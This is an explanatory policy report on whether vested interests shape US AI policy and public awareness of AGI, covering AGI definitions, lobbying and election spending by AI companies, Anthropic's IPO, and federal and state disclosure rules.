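# Vested interests in AI policy and public awareness of AGI

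## The claim and what it assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, regulations and public spending that shape how companies build, sell and use AI. In the United States, Congress, the president and the state legislatures make this policy, while companies, investors, trade unions and campaign groups try to influence them. Part of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Several of the largest technology companies say they intend to build it.

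A common complaint about AI policy is that vested interests shape it, meaning groups that gain or lose materially from the policies they try to influence. In this view, a handful of companies and investors stand to make enormous sums from AI, and government rules will affect how much. They spend heavily on elections and lobbyists, mostly where voters don't look, so legislators hear one side and never vote on the options that would cost the companies most. The complaint is also that most people barely know what AGI is or that anyone is building it. In its strongest form, the claim is that the companies' influence keeps the public uninformed, and that the companies meet little resistance as a result.

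Campaign-finance reformers, critics of the technology industry and people who fear human extinction from AI each make part of the claim. They disagree on important points, including whether the public hears too little or too much about AGI.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the law requires lobbyists and many political donors to file public reports and where most of the leading AI companies are based. A finding about Congress may not apply in the UK or the EU, and is even less likely to apply in China.

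### What AGI and superintelligence mean

AGI has no agreed definition or threshold. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists several definitions. The earliest, from a 1997 discussion of international security, describes systems that rival the human brain and could work in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions use only economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. METR uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on projects that last months.

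*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a lower standard, defining AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Such a system could still fail to meet METR's standard, since the median person cannot run a months-long engineering project as an expert would. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also requires the system to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans, which many definitions leave implicit.

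More evidence about what AI systems can do will not settle what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a research team that in 2023 reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Other researchers largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The same paper notes that rival parties can exploit the term's vagueness. That matters for a study of vested interests because the definition is worth money when a contract or statute depends on it. The $100 billion test, for example, came from an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

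Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem. AI companies have been moving towards the term "superintelligence". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence" and the growing preference of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for "superintelligence" over "AGI". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman look ahead to superintelligence and argue for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people. A pollster who asks only about "AGI" may therefore be using a term the companies have begun to drop.

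The most relevant companies here are the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. According to Aguirre, the founders of DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI set them up specifically to develop AGI, and by early 2025 Meta and Microsoft were on substantially the same path.

Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They list some recent results: a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time; the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, found and confirmed by AI working on its own, with draft repairs.

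### How a law gets made and where money enters

A bill becomes US federal law when both the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills never get out of committee. Vested interests that oppose new rules can try to stop a bill at several stages and need to succeed at only one of them.

States make their own laws in much the same way, with a governor in place of the president. A state law binds only within that state, but a company may find it cheaper to change a product everywhere than to keep a separate version for California. This makes federal preemption important. Preemption means that a national law blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject, so a single lenient federal rule could replace many stricter state ones. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Congress would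 not pass a law forbidding states to regulate AI for a decade, and that President Trump then tried to enforce the same rule by executive order in December 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it is not a statute and cannot by itself repeal a state law.

Lobbying is paid contact with officials to influence policy, and federal lobbyists must report their work every quarter. Election spending falls under separate rules. A person may give only a few thousand dollars per election directly to a candidate for Congress, and a corporation may not give to the candidate from its own funds. Large donors therefore use a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates, so it buys its own advertisements for or against them. A dark money group, usually a non-profit, also spends on politics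 but does not have to name its funders. If it gives to a super PAC, the public record shows the group's name but not who funded it.

AI investors and executives fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that focuses on congressional races. Its non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI's main cause as federal regulation of AI in place of state regulation. The donors want to influence legislation as much as elections. *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC article that a congressman's office reposted, ties the spending directly to AI bills under development in Congress.

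### Who makes the claim

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, presents the version of the claim closest to ordinary politics. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, describes an "incredibly small group" of corporations, executives and investors who buy influence and drown out everyone else. It names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies, and Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the individuals. It puts their combined giving ahead of the 2026 midterm elections at over $180 million, and says they are following the recent example of the cryptocurrency industry and the earlier one of oil and drug companies.

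Two details in the centre's case fit poorly with the popular complaint. It calls the election spending an "open effort", which suggests that these donors are not hiding their aims. It also argues that Americans have plenty to say about AI, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed the construction of data centres in their area. The centre's complaint is that politicians neglect such views, and this does not depend on whether anyone has heard of AGI. The spending total also combines gifts from rival firms, so it is evidence of dominance only if those firms want the same laws.

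The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, focuses more on ideas than on donations. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that a few dominant firms have shaped the whole field around the computing power, data and skilled staff they already control. *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute's chapter in that work, argues that talk of AGI serves the companies because a vague and supposedly imminent breakthrough can justify almost any investment. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) challenges policymakers to explain why they act as if AGI were imminent. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is milder, taking long-term risks seriously but objecting that AGI and superintelligence get outsized attention when existing models already need governing. If these critics are right, a campaign to teach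 the public about AGI could benefit the companies.

AI safety advocates want such a campaign. ControlAI, which seeks an international ban on superintelligence, has made awareness its whole strategy. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call basic awareness the main bottleneck in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They report over 300 meetings with lawmakers, and say nobody had explained the risk of extinction to most of them before. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by their colleague García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians in person, on a subject that many had not encountered a year earlier.

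This evidence is testimony from campaigners about politicians who agreed to see them, not a survey, and the first of the two accounts is also an appeal for funds. It is also going out of date, at least in Britain. In December 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). More than 100 UK parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reported in July that politicians in London increasingly think it should be.

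Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, comes closest to stating the whole claim. In California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, Miotti accuses AI companies of "lobbying hard to slow down public awareness" of the extinction risk. But the longer account by Miotti and colleagues puts most of the blame on experts who voice their fears at parties but keep quiet in public, and on company leaders who soften their language. These are different problems, and stricter lobbying rules would not get scientists to speak publicly. Aguirre gives another explanation, which is that the public cannot see the technology itself because companies have their next generation of systems before anyone outside knows what those systems can do.

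### Five premises, and what would count against them

The versions share some assumptions and drop others. Taken apart, the full claim needs five:

1. A small set of actors has large commercial stakes in AI policy.
2. Much of their influence happens out of public view.
3. Their resources change what governments debate and decide.
4. The public knows little about AGI.
5. There is a causal link between what those resources achieve and what the public does not know.

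There is little doubt that the stakes are large, since Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. The "small set" part of the claim is weaker. It would be wrong if stakes in AI policy were spread across much of the economy, or if the big players wanted opposite rules. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, found that clients in virtually every sector lobbied on AI in 2025, and that software and services companies accounted for only 30% of the lobbyists. A bank that wants to use AI and a company that wants to sell it may both lobby, but they may well disagree about who should pay when it goes wrong. The claim would also be weaker if conviction drove the main actors more than profit did. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, argues that ideology plays a large part in the race to AGI.

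Secrecy is harder to test, because nobody can count influence that leaves no trace. A fair test is how much of the influence an outsider can reconstruct from filings, published documents and ordinary reporting. If an outsider can reconstruct most of it, the premise fails, even if few voters ever look. Disclosure can also be partial. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), Campaign Legal Center describes a complaint alleging that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network routed payments through shell companies. The complaint concerns where the money went, and the network's wealthy backers were already publicly known.

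It is hard to tell whether the resources work without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Campaign Legal Center sees clear "returns" on the industry's gifts to the Trump administration, but a president who already disliked regulation might have acted the same way without them. The strongest version of the premise that the resources work is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. A subtler version is agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and options get discussed. Evidence against both would include defeats for well-funded candidates, laws that pass over the companies' objections, and full consideration of proposals the companies dislike. The political setting is not obviously friendly to the industry. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) found that both parties agreed Congress needs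 to write more rules for AI, even as the groups spent heavily on the midterms.

Public knowledge of AGI can be measured at several levels. A person may have heard the term, be able to say what it means, know that companies are building it, or bring it up unprompted, and the last three are harder tests than the first. Surveys showing that most people could describe the goal and knew that firms were pursuing it would refute the premise. Widespread worry about AI would not, since people can fear for their jobs without knowing what AGI is. Failure to define the term is only weak evidence of ignorance, because specialists cannot agree on a definition either. Knowledge also differs from salience, which is how much an issue matters to voters when they think about politics.

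The causal link could run in either direction. Companies might create public ignorance of AGI by lobbying against disclosure or playing down the danger. Or the ignorance might have ordinary causes, such as a technical subject and busy lives, and simply make it easier for companies to get the policies they want. The first explanation is hard to square with how loudly companies announce that they are building AGI, when they supposedly want it kept quiet. It could still be right if they advertise the product and play down the risk, but then the public would be ignorant of the danger, which a survey about the word "AGI" would not measure. If the second explanation is right, companies should do best on questions few people follow and lose ground as attention grows. It would count against this explanation if attention rose and companies kept winning just as easily, or if they lost as often on obscure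 questions as on prominent ones.

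## Who has a stake in AI policy

A vested interest is a person or organisation that has something material to gain or lose from a policy and tries to influence it. The material gain can be money, a job or control of an organisation, and it must go beyond what the public as a whole gets. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in the chip maker Nvidia gains when AI spending grows, but is not a vested interest in AI policy unless they try to influence it. A campaigner with nothing material to gain or lose from the policy isn't one either.

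A stake that everyone shares is not a vested interest. If AI cures a disease or causes a disaster, a chief executive and a bus driver both have their health at stake, and that stake gives neither of them a special reason to want a bad policy. A company that talks about the shared stake may also have a private one, and the private one needs checking.

Ideological commitment is also different from a vested interest. People who expect AI to save humanity, or to destroy it, may push for their preferred policies as hard as any investor. One test is whether they would hold the same position if it cost them money. This test is hard to apply in AI because many of these people own shares in AI companies.

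Expertise causes similar confusion. Legislators need to hear from people who know how the models work, but many of those people have a financial interest because they work for companies that pay them partly in shares.

### Who gains and who loses

| Group | Policies that help it | Policies that hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Light or uniform rules, government contracts, freedom to train on copyrighted work | Liability for harm, limits on training or releasing models |
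| Chip makers | Anything that increases AI computing, open export markets | Export controls, caps on computing power |
| Cloud and data-centre firms | Quick permits, cheap electricity | Local bans on construction |
| Venture investors | Low barriers for start-ups, easy share sales | High fixed costs of compliance |
| Staff holding shares | Whatever raises their employer's value | Whatever lowers it |
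| Firms that use AI | Cheap models from competing suppliers, liability that falls on the developer | Liability for faults in models they bought |
| Publishers and artists | Payment for training on their work | Broad copyright exceptions |
| Unions | Limits on automation, a say in how employers use AI | Rules that let employers replace staff freely |

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put the company's value at $1.27 trillion at the end of that day. This figure appears to exclude shares that staff have options to buy, since Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, gave a higher total eight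 days earlier at a lower share price. Investors valued OpenAI, which is still private, at $1.25 trillion in November, below the $1.5 trillion it first sought, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

Revenues are far smaller. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Most of the increase was very recent, with $11.5 billion coming in a single quarter (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). Accounts of OpenAI's revenue conflict. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO* cites a company figure of $50 billion a year at the current rate of sales, while *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina,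 2026) reports revenue nearing $70 billion.

Share prices this far above revenue depend on profits that investors expect years from now, and policy can change those profits. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron interviewed, thinks Anthropic's future could depend on how the midterm elections affect AI regulation. If a law changed the company's value by 1%, its shareholders would gain or lose nearly $13 billion. That is about 70 times the $180 million in political giving by the AI industry that Campaign Legal Center counted before the midterms.

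Many of those shareholders work at the company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Cameron reports that employees' options and other equity were worth over $270 billion at the first day's closing price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the average stake at over $40 million. The definition covers anyone who advises officials on AI law while holding such a stake, but it excludes most of these employees because few of them lobby.

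Venture investors have done well too. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's firm, put $435 million into Anthropic and now has a stake worth around $7 billion. Campaign Legal Center names Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia as the major venture firms in AI.

Chip and cloud companies sell to AI companies and also own parts of them. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia. Google, Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, were among the investors that agreed in advance to buy into Anthropic's share sale. The AI companies' orders from their suppliers are even larger. Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus described at least $518 billion in infrastructure commitments over a decade, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $16.8 Billion Revenue Shapes Proposed IPO Debate* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,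 who read the public version closely, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). These suppliers have little stake in which AI company wins, but a policy that slowed all of them would hurt the suppliers too.

Companies that use AI have mixed interests. They want cheap models, but their supplier may become a competitor. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that model developers could extend their market power into their customers' industries. As early evidence that the models matter economically, they also cite the education company Chegg, whose share price fell 48% after it reported that ChatGPT was affecting its business.

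Groups that oppose the technology companies on AI policy are vested interests too. Publishers and authors want payment for the use of their work in training, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay some of them $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to limit how studios use AI, and the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have campaigned for laws requiring a human in self-driving lorries. These groups may be right about what is good for the public, but they also have incomes to protect, so a definition of vested interests that covered only technology companies would single out one side of the debate.

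### Why small groups organise more easily

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard explanation of why concentrated interests often out-organise the public. When a group wins a policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to let the others pay. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit can be large enough to justify paying for the whole campaign alone, but no member of a large group gains that much.

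Suppose a proposed rule would cost one firm $1 billion and save 100 million people $10 each, which is also $1 billion in total. Suppose also that a $10 million campaign can shift the chance of the rule passing by five percentage points in either direction.

For the firm, five points are worth $50 million on average. It pays for the campaign and comes out $40 million ahead.

The public could do just as well. If everyone gave ten cents, they would raise $10 million, and each person would gain 50 cents on average. But one person's ten cents pays for only a hundred-millionth of the campaign. It shifts the odds by five ten-billionths, which is worth half a millionth of a cent to someone with $10 at stake. One person's choice doesn't affect whether others give, so each person does better by keeping the ten cents, and the campaign never starts.

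Even a large personal stake may not make it worthwhile for someone to spend money reducing a risk. Suppose each person values avoiding a danger at $10 million, roughly what US agencies use for the value of a life. On the same assumptions, spending ten cents brings that person only half a cent of expected benefit. So Olson's argument can apply even to a risk of extinction, where everyone has a large stake.

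The calculation changes for people who care about others. Someone who counts the savings of all 100 million people in the first example gets 50 cents of expected benefit for ten cents, and will give. This helps explain why committed believers and rich donors start so many public-interest campaigns. Olson also wrote that groups can get contributions by offering members something non-members can't get, or by making people pay. Unions have done both.

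In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the argument to technology and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they are organised and voters are not. But the argument is only about who organises, and organised groups can still lose. Voting takes little effort, and a politician may adopt a popular cause that no group has funded. Some members of the public also have concentrated interests. People who live beside a planned data centre face noise and perhaps higher electricity bills, they know who their neighbours are, and on Olson's reasoning they should organise fairly easily. If two firms on opposite sides each have $1 billion at stake, their campaigns may cancel out.

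### Anthropic and other hard cases

Anthropic meets the definition because it profits from AI, lobbies, and has given money to a group that supports candidates who favour AI rules. It also backs some regulation that would apply to itself, so some people treat it as a different kind of actor.

Its legal form offers some support for that view. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against responsible development of AI, as Axios explained in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). But shareholders' interests still count. Its safety position may also harm the company. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that this position could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc reported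 in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). But it might also win the company customers and staff.

Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the development of more capable AI on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Fear for humanity could reasonably lead a company to want this, since stopping alone might only hand the lead to a rival, but fear of losing market share would too. We can therefore infer little about a company's motive from its support for rules that bind everyone.

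All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fore. With stakes of over $20 billion each, they would still keep more than $4 billion apiece, and Mowshowitz expects them to go on running the company through a special class of share. Anthropic is still an interested party, so it is useful to ask what it would gain from each policy it supports.

The pledges total more than $110 billion, so charities that fund AI safety may come to depend heavily on the value of an AI company. Some investors in AI companies already support AI safety work. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, funds many AI safety groups and has supported fellowships that place technology specialists in congressional offices. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as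 was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

Whether a donor who holds Anthropic shares counts as a vested interest depends on the policy. A ban on superintelligence would probably destroy much of Anthropic's value, so a shareholder who funds a campaign for one is acting against a financial interest. Strict limits on chip sales to Chinese competitors could raise that value, so a shareholder who campaigns for them has a conflict of interest. If the donor has already committed the shares to charity, a higher share price doesn't enrich the household, but it gives the foundation more to spend. The groups that receive the grants also have an interest, because their budgets depend on donors continuing to think AI is dangerous.

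Academics' stakes vary just as much. A professor who consults for an AI company or owns its shares has a personal stake. A professor whose university or institute takes company money has a weaker stake, though the institution may not want to upset a donor. The Brookings Institution, which published Vipra and Korinek's paper, discloses funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. The paper nevertheless argues that regulators may need to treat the most advanced developers like public utilities, with oversight of prices and quality, which those donors would be unlikely to ask for.

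Governments fit the definition awkwardly because they make the policy, but they can have a direct financial stake. The US government took a share of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's November funding round, according to Reuters. Governments also want economic growth and military power, so they may try to build up the AI industry while regulating it. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that companies building general-purpose models should regulate themselves under the EU's AI Act. At the time, France and Germany each had a promising young AI company.

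### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that two groups gained from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Yandle argued that regulation often has both kinds of support. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI, describing safety campaigners as the Baptists and executives who seek protection from competitors as the bootleggers. Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups, which such rules might keep out of the market.

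The charge has a plausible mechanism, since much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. A $10 million compliance cost would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for half a year but could bankrupt a start-up. Dickinson argues that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench the companies already in the market, and prefers general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence. Exempting small developers does not fully solve the problem. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's most capable models will cover many more models as the technology improves, including models from firms that can't afford to comply.

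Ball's remedy is to regulate large companies instead of individual models. He also proposes letting companies volunteer for inspection by government-licensed private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A safety measure like this can also benefit companies commercially. The protection would be most valuable to companies with many customers and a lot to lose in court.

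A good reply to the charge is that the leading companies may not need regulation to shut out competitors. Training a leading model costs a lot and each further use costs little, so the average cost falls as a developer grows. Vipra and Korinek conclude that this part of the market tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier, or a very few, can serve it more cheaply than many. They argue that concentration would arise without any safety law, and they see it as a reason for regulation. They accept that concentration brings a risk of regulatory capture, but add that a developer with fewer competitors may face less pressure to release products before they are safe.

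The companies' behaviour also counts against the charge. If safety rules reliably kept out rivals, the largest firms should have supported them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. They may still want some protection, because a company can oppose a strict state bill while hoping for a mild national one. The charge is strongest for rules that require a licence or lengthy approval before a model's release, and weak for a requirement that only very large firms publish their safety plans.

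### Where the companies disagree

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and run them. Others keep the weights private and sell access. Ball notes that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them, and can't guarantee that safeguards stay in place, because anyone with the weights can remove them. A closed developer could afford to comply with a law that required monitoring or lasting safeguards, but an open one might find it impossible. Chip makers can gain from free models because these still need hardware to run on.

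Nvidia and Anthropic are close partners, and Nvidia owns part of Anthropic, but they disagree about export controls on advanced chips. Nvidia wants to sell these chips in China and has lobbied against controls. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on national security grounds, and would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had less computing power.

The AI industry is also divided over state laws. The backers of Leading the Future want federal rules to replace state ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

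On other questions the industry does look united. Nearly all of these companies want more electricity, faster construction of data centres and the right to train on copyrighted material.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Someone's stake in a policy is a reason to check what they say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Even though Andreessen would profit from lighter rules, a particular rule might still crush start-ups. The way to find out is to estimate what compliance would cost them.

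The motives behind a claim matter more when outsiders have to take it on trust. Anyone can examine Vipra and Korinek's reasoning about fixed costs, regardless of who funds Brookings. Far fewer people can check what a company says about the dangers of a model it hasn't released, so the company's interests are a fair reason to doubt such claims.

It isn't always obvious which way those interests push. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). A company selling shares has a legal reason to list every serious risk, because investors can sue over one it left out, so the warning is not clearly an admission against interest. The company also has a commercial reason to keep the language mild, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down. A reader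 who knows only that Anthropic has a stake can't tell whether the warning is overstated or understated, and would have to look at the evidence about the models themselves.

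## Which kinds of influence the public can see

Critics often call the AI industry's influence invisible, which can mean three things. Some influence is undisclosed because no law requires anyone to report it. For example, a non-profit that buys political advertisements can usually keep its donors' names secret. Other influence is disclosed but little noticed. Companies report their lobbying every quarter, but hardly any voters read the reports. Influence can also go unrecognised, when the facts are public but people don't think of them as influence. Few people who hear a professor testify about AI would ask who paid for the professor's laboratory.

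The public can miss influence because a donor is hidden or because nobody reads the filings that disclose it. A disclosure law can help only with the first problem, so it matters which one a critic means.

### Federal lobbying

Lobbying of the US federal government is the best documented channel of influence. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an organisation with its own lobbyists must register with Congress if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The US House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to lobby, contacts officials more than once and, over three months, spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. Each quarter the organisation reports the issues and bills it lobbied on, the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted, its lobbyists' names and a single spending total.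 Anyone can search the reports online.

The reports don't name the officials whom the lobbyists met, and they don't have to give the organisation's position on a bill. They also omit the names of people who lobby only occasionally. In one example from the guidance, a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract. The company must count the cost of the trip, but it doesn't list the chief executive as a lobbyist. Similarly, if Sam Altman spent a day with senators, OpenAI could count the cost without listing him as a lobbyist.

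Many conversations with officials fall outside the law because of the position the official holds. The law covers contacts with members of Congress and their staff, but in the executive branch it mostly covers contacts with political appointees, White House staff and senior military officers. A company scientist who discusses testing standards with a career civil servant is generally not making a lobbying contact, even if the civil servant then writes the standard.

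Within those limits, the reports are fairly reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks a sample every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated that 94% of filers could document their income and expenses. But 22% of reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed their earlier federal jobs. Enforcement is slow. Congress referred 12,391 cases of missing reports to the Justice Department between 2016 and 2025, and lobbyists had corrected about 46% by the end of that period. The auditors sample filed reports, so they can't find people who should have registered but never did.

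### How much AI companies spend on it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported the figure on 21 October in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

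Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that by the middle of 2026 the company had passed its total for all of 2025. Even so, it spent only about $1 on federal lobbying for every $4,500 of revenue in the first half of 2026.

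The published totals don't always agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives second-quarter figures for the three companies that add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million. Double counting may be the cause. A company's own total should already include its payments to outside lobbying firms, so LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a database of the filings, warns against adding the two together. Both accounts show spending rising, so the disagreement affects the size of the totals more than the trend.

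Drug companies spend far more on lobbying than the three AI companies. Makers of drugs and health products spent a record $457.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and over $131 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to an article by the research group OpenSecrets that the radio station KNSI carried. Bloomberg Government's *PhRMA Lobbying Remains Near Record High, PBMs Drop* (2026) found that their main trade association spent $12.2 million in that quarter. That is well above the AI companies' combined total for the third quarter.

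The gap remains in a wider count, which is fairer than comparing three companies with a whole industry. In *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, put first-quarter spending by 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million, less than a sixth of the drug industry's. LegiList counted $5.33 billion in total federal lobbying spending in 2025. AI companies are therefore a small but fast-growing part of federal lobbying spending. Their lobbying staff looks more formidable. Issue One found that six of the companies had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress.

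### Why the totals don't show spending on AI

A company reports one figure for all its lobbying. Meta lobbies on children's safety, privacy and tax as well as AI, so AI could account for most of its $5.9 million or very little. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to interpret because AI is their whole business, but Stan noted that even they reported lobbying on cloud computing and defence procurement.

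Lobbying totals reported by different companies may not cover the same activities. A company can use the standard accounting method, which leaves out most state lobbying and the cost of placing advertisements that urge voters to contact Congress. It can instead use the tax code's definitions, but then it must include those costs. One company could therefore report more than another while doing less lobbying in Washington.

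Some researchers count lobbyists instead of dollars. Public Citizen found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring, and unions, universities, campaign groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the rest. These counts are better evidence of an imbalance than the dollar totals.

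Public Citizen's count misses some AI lobbyists and gives too much weight to others. Lobbyists choose a subject from a fixed list that has no entry for AI, so Public Citizen had to search the descriptions that lobbyists typed in. A lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" while working for a data-centre company would not appear. Someone who mentioned AI once in a year also counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. Truthout describes how the defence contractors Honeywell and Huntington Ingalls have added AI to their existing lobbying on military budgets. Much of that lobbying would have happened without AI.

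Estimates of the money spent on AI lobbying are even less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Government figure of $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That increase implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the reported record. The two estimates must use different methods, so they do not form a single series.

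### States, Brussels and London

Federal totals miss a lot of AI lobbying because many AI bills are in state legislatures. Fortune (2026) notes that big technology companies also spend heavily on state and local politics. Each state sets its own disclosure rules, and no agency adds up the reported amounts.

In California, companies that employ lobbyists must file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State listing the bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to give their position. The legislature's bill analyses often list the organisations that wrote in to support or oppose a bill. Colorado and Iowa require lobbyists to declare which side they are on. In these ways, a state can reveal more than the federal government does. But finding out how much OpenAI spent on lobbying nationwide means combining records from dozens of separate databases, so little of this information reaches voters.

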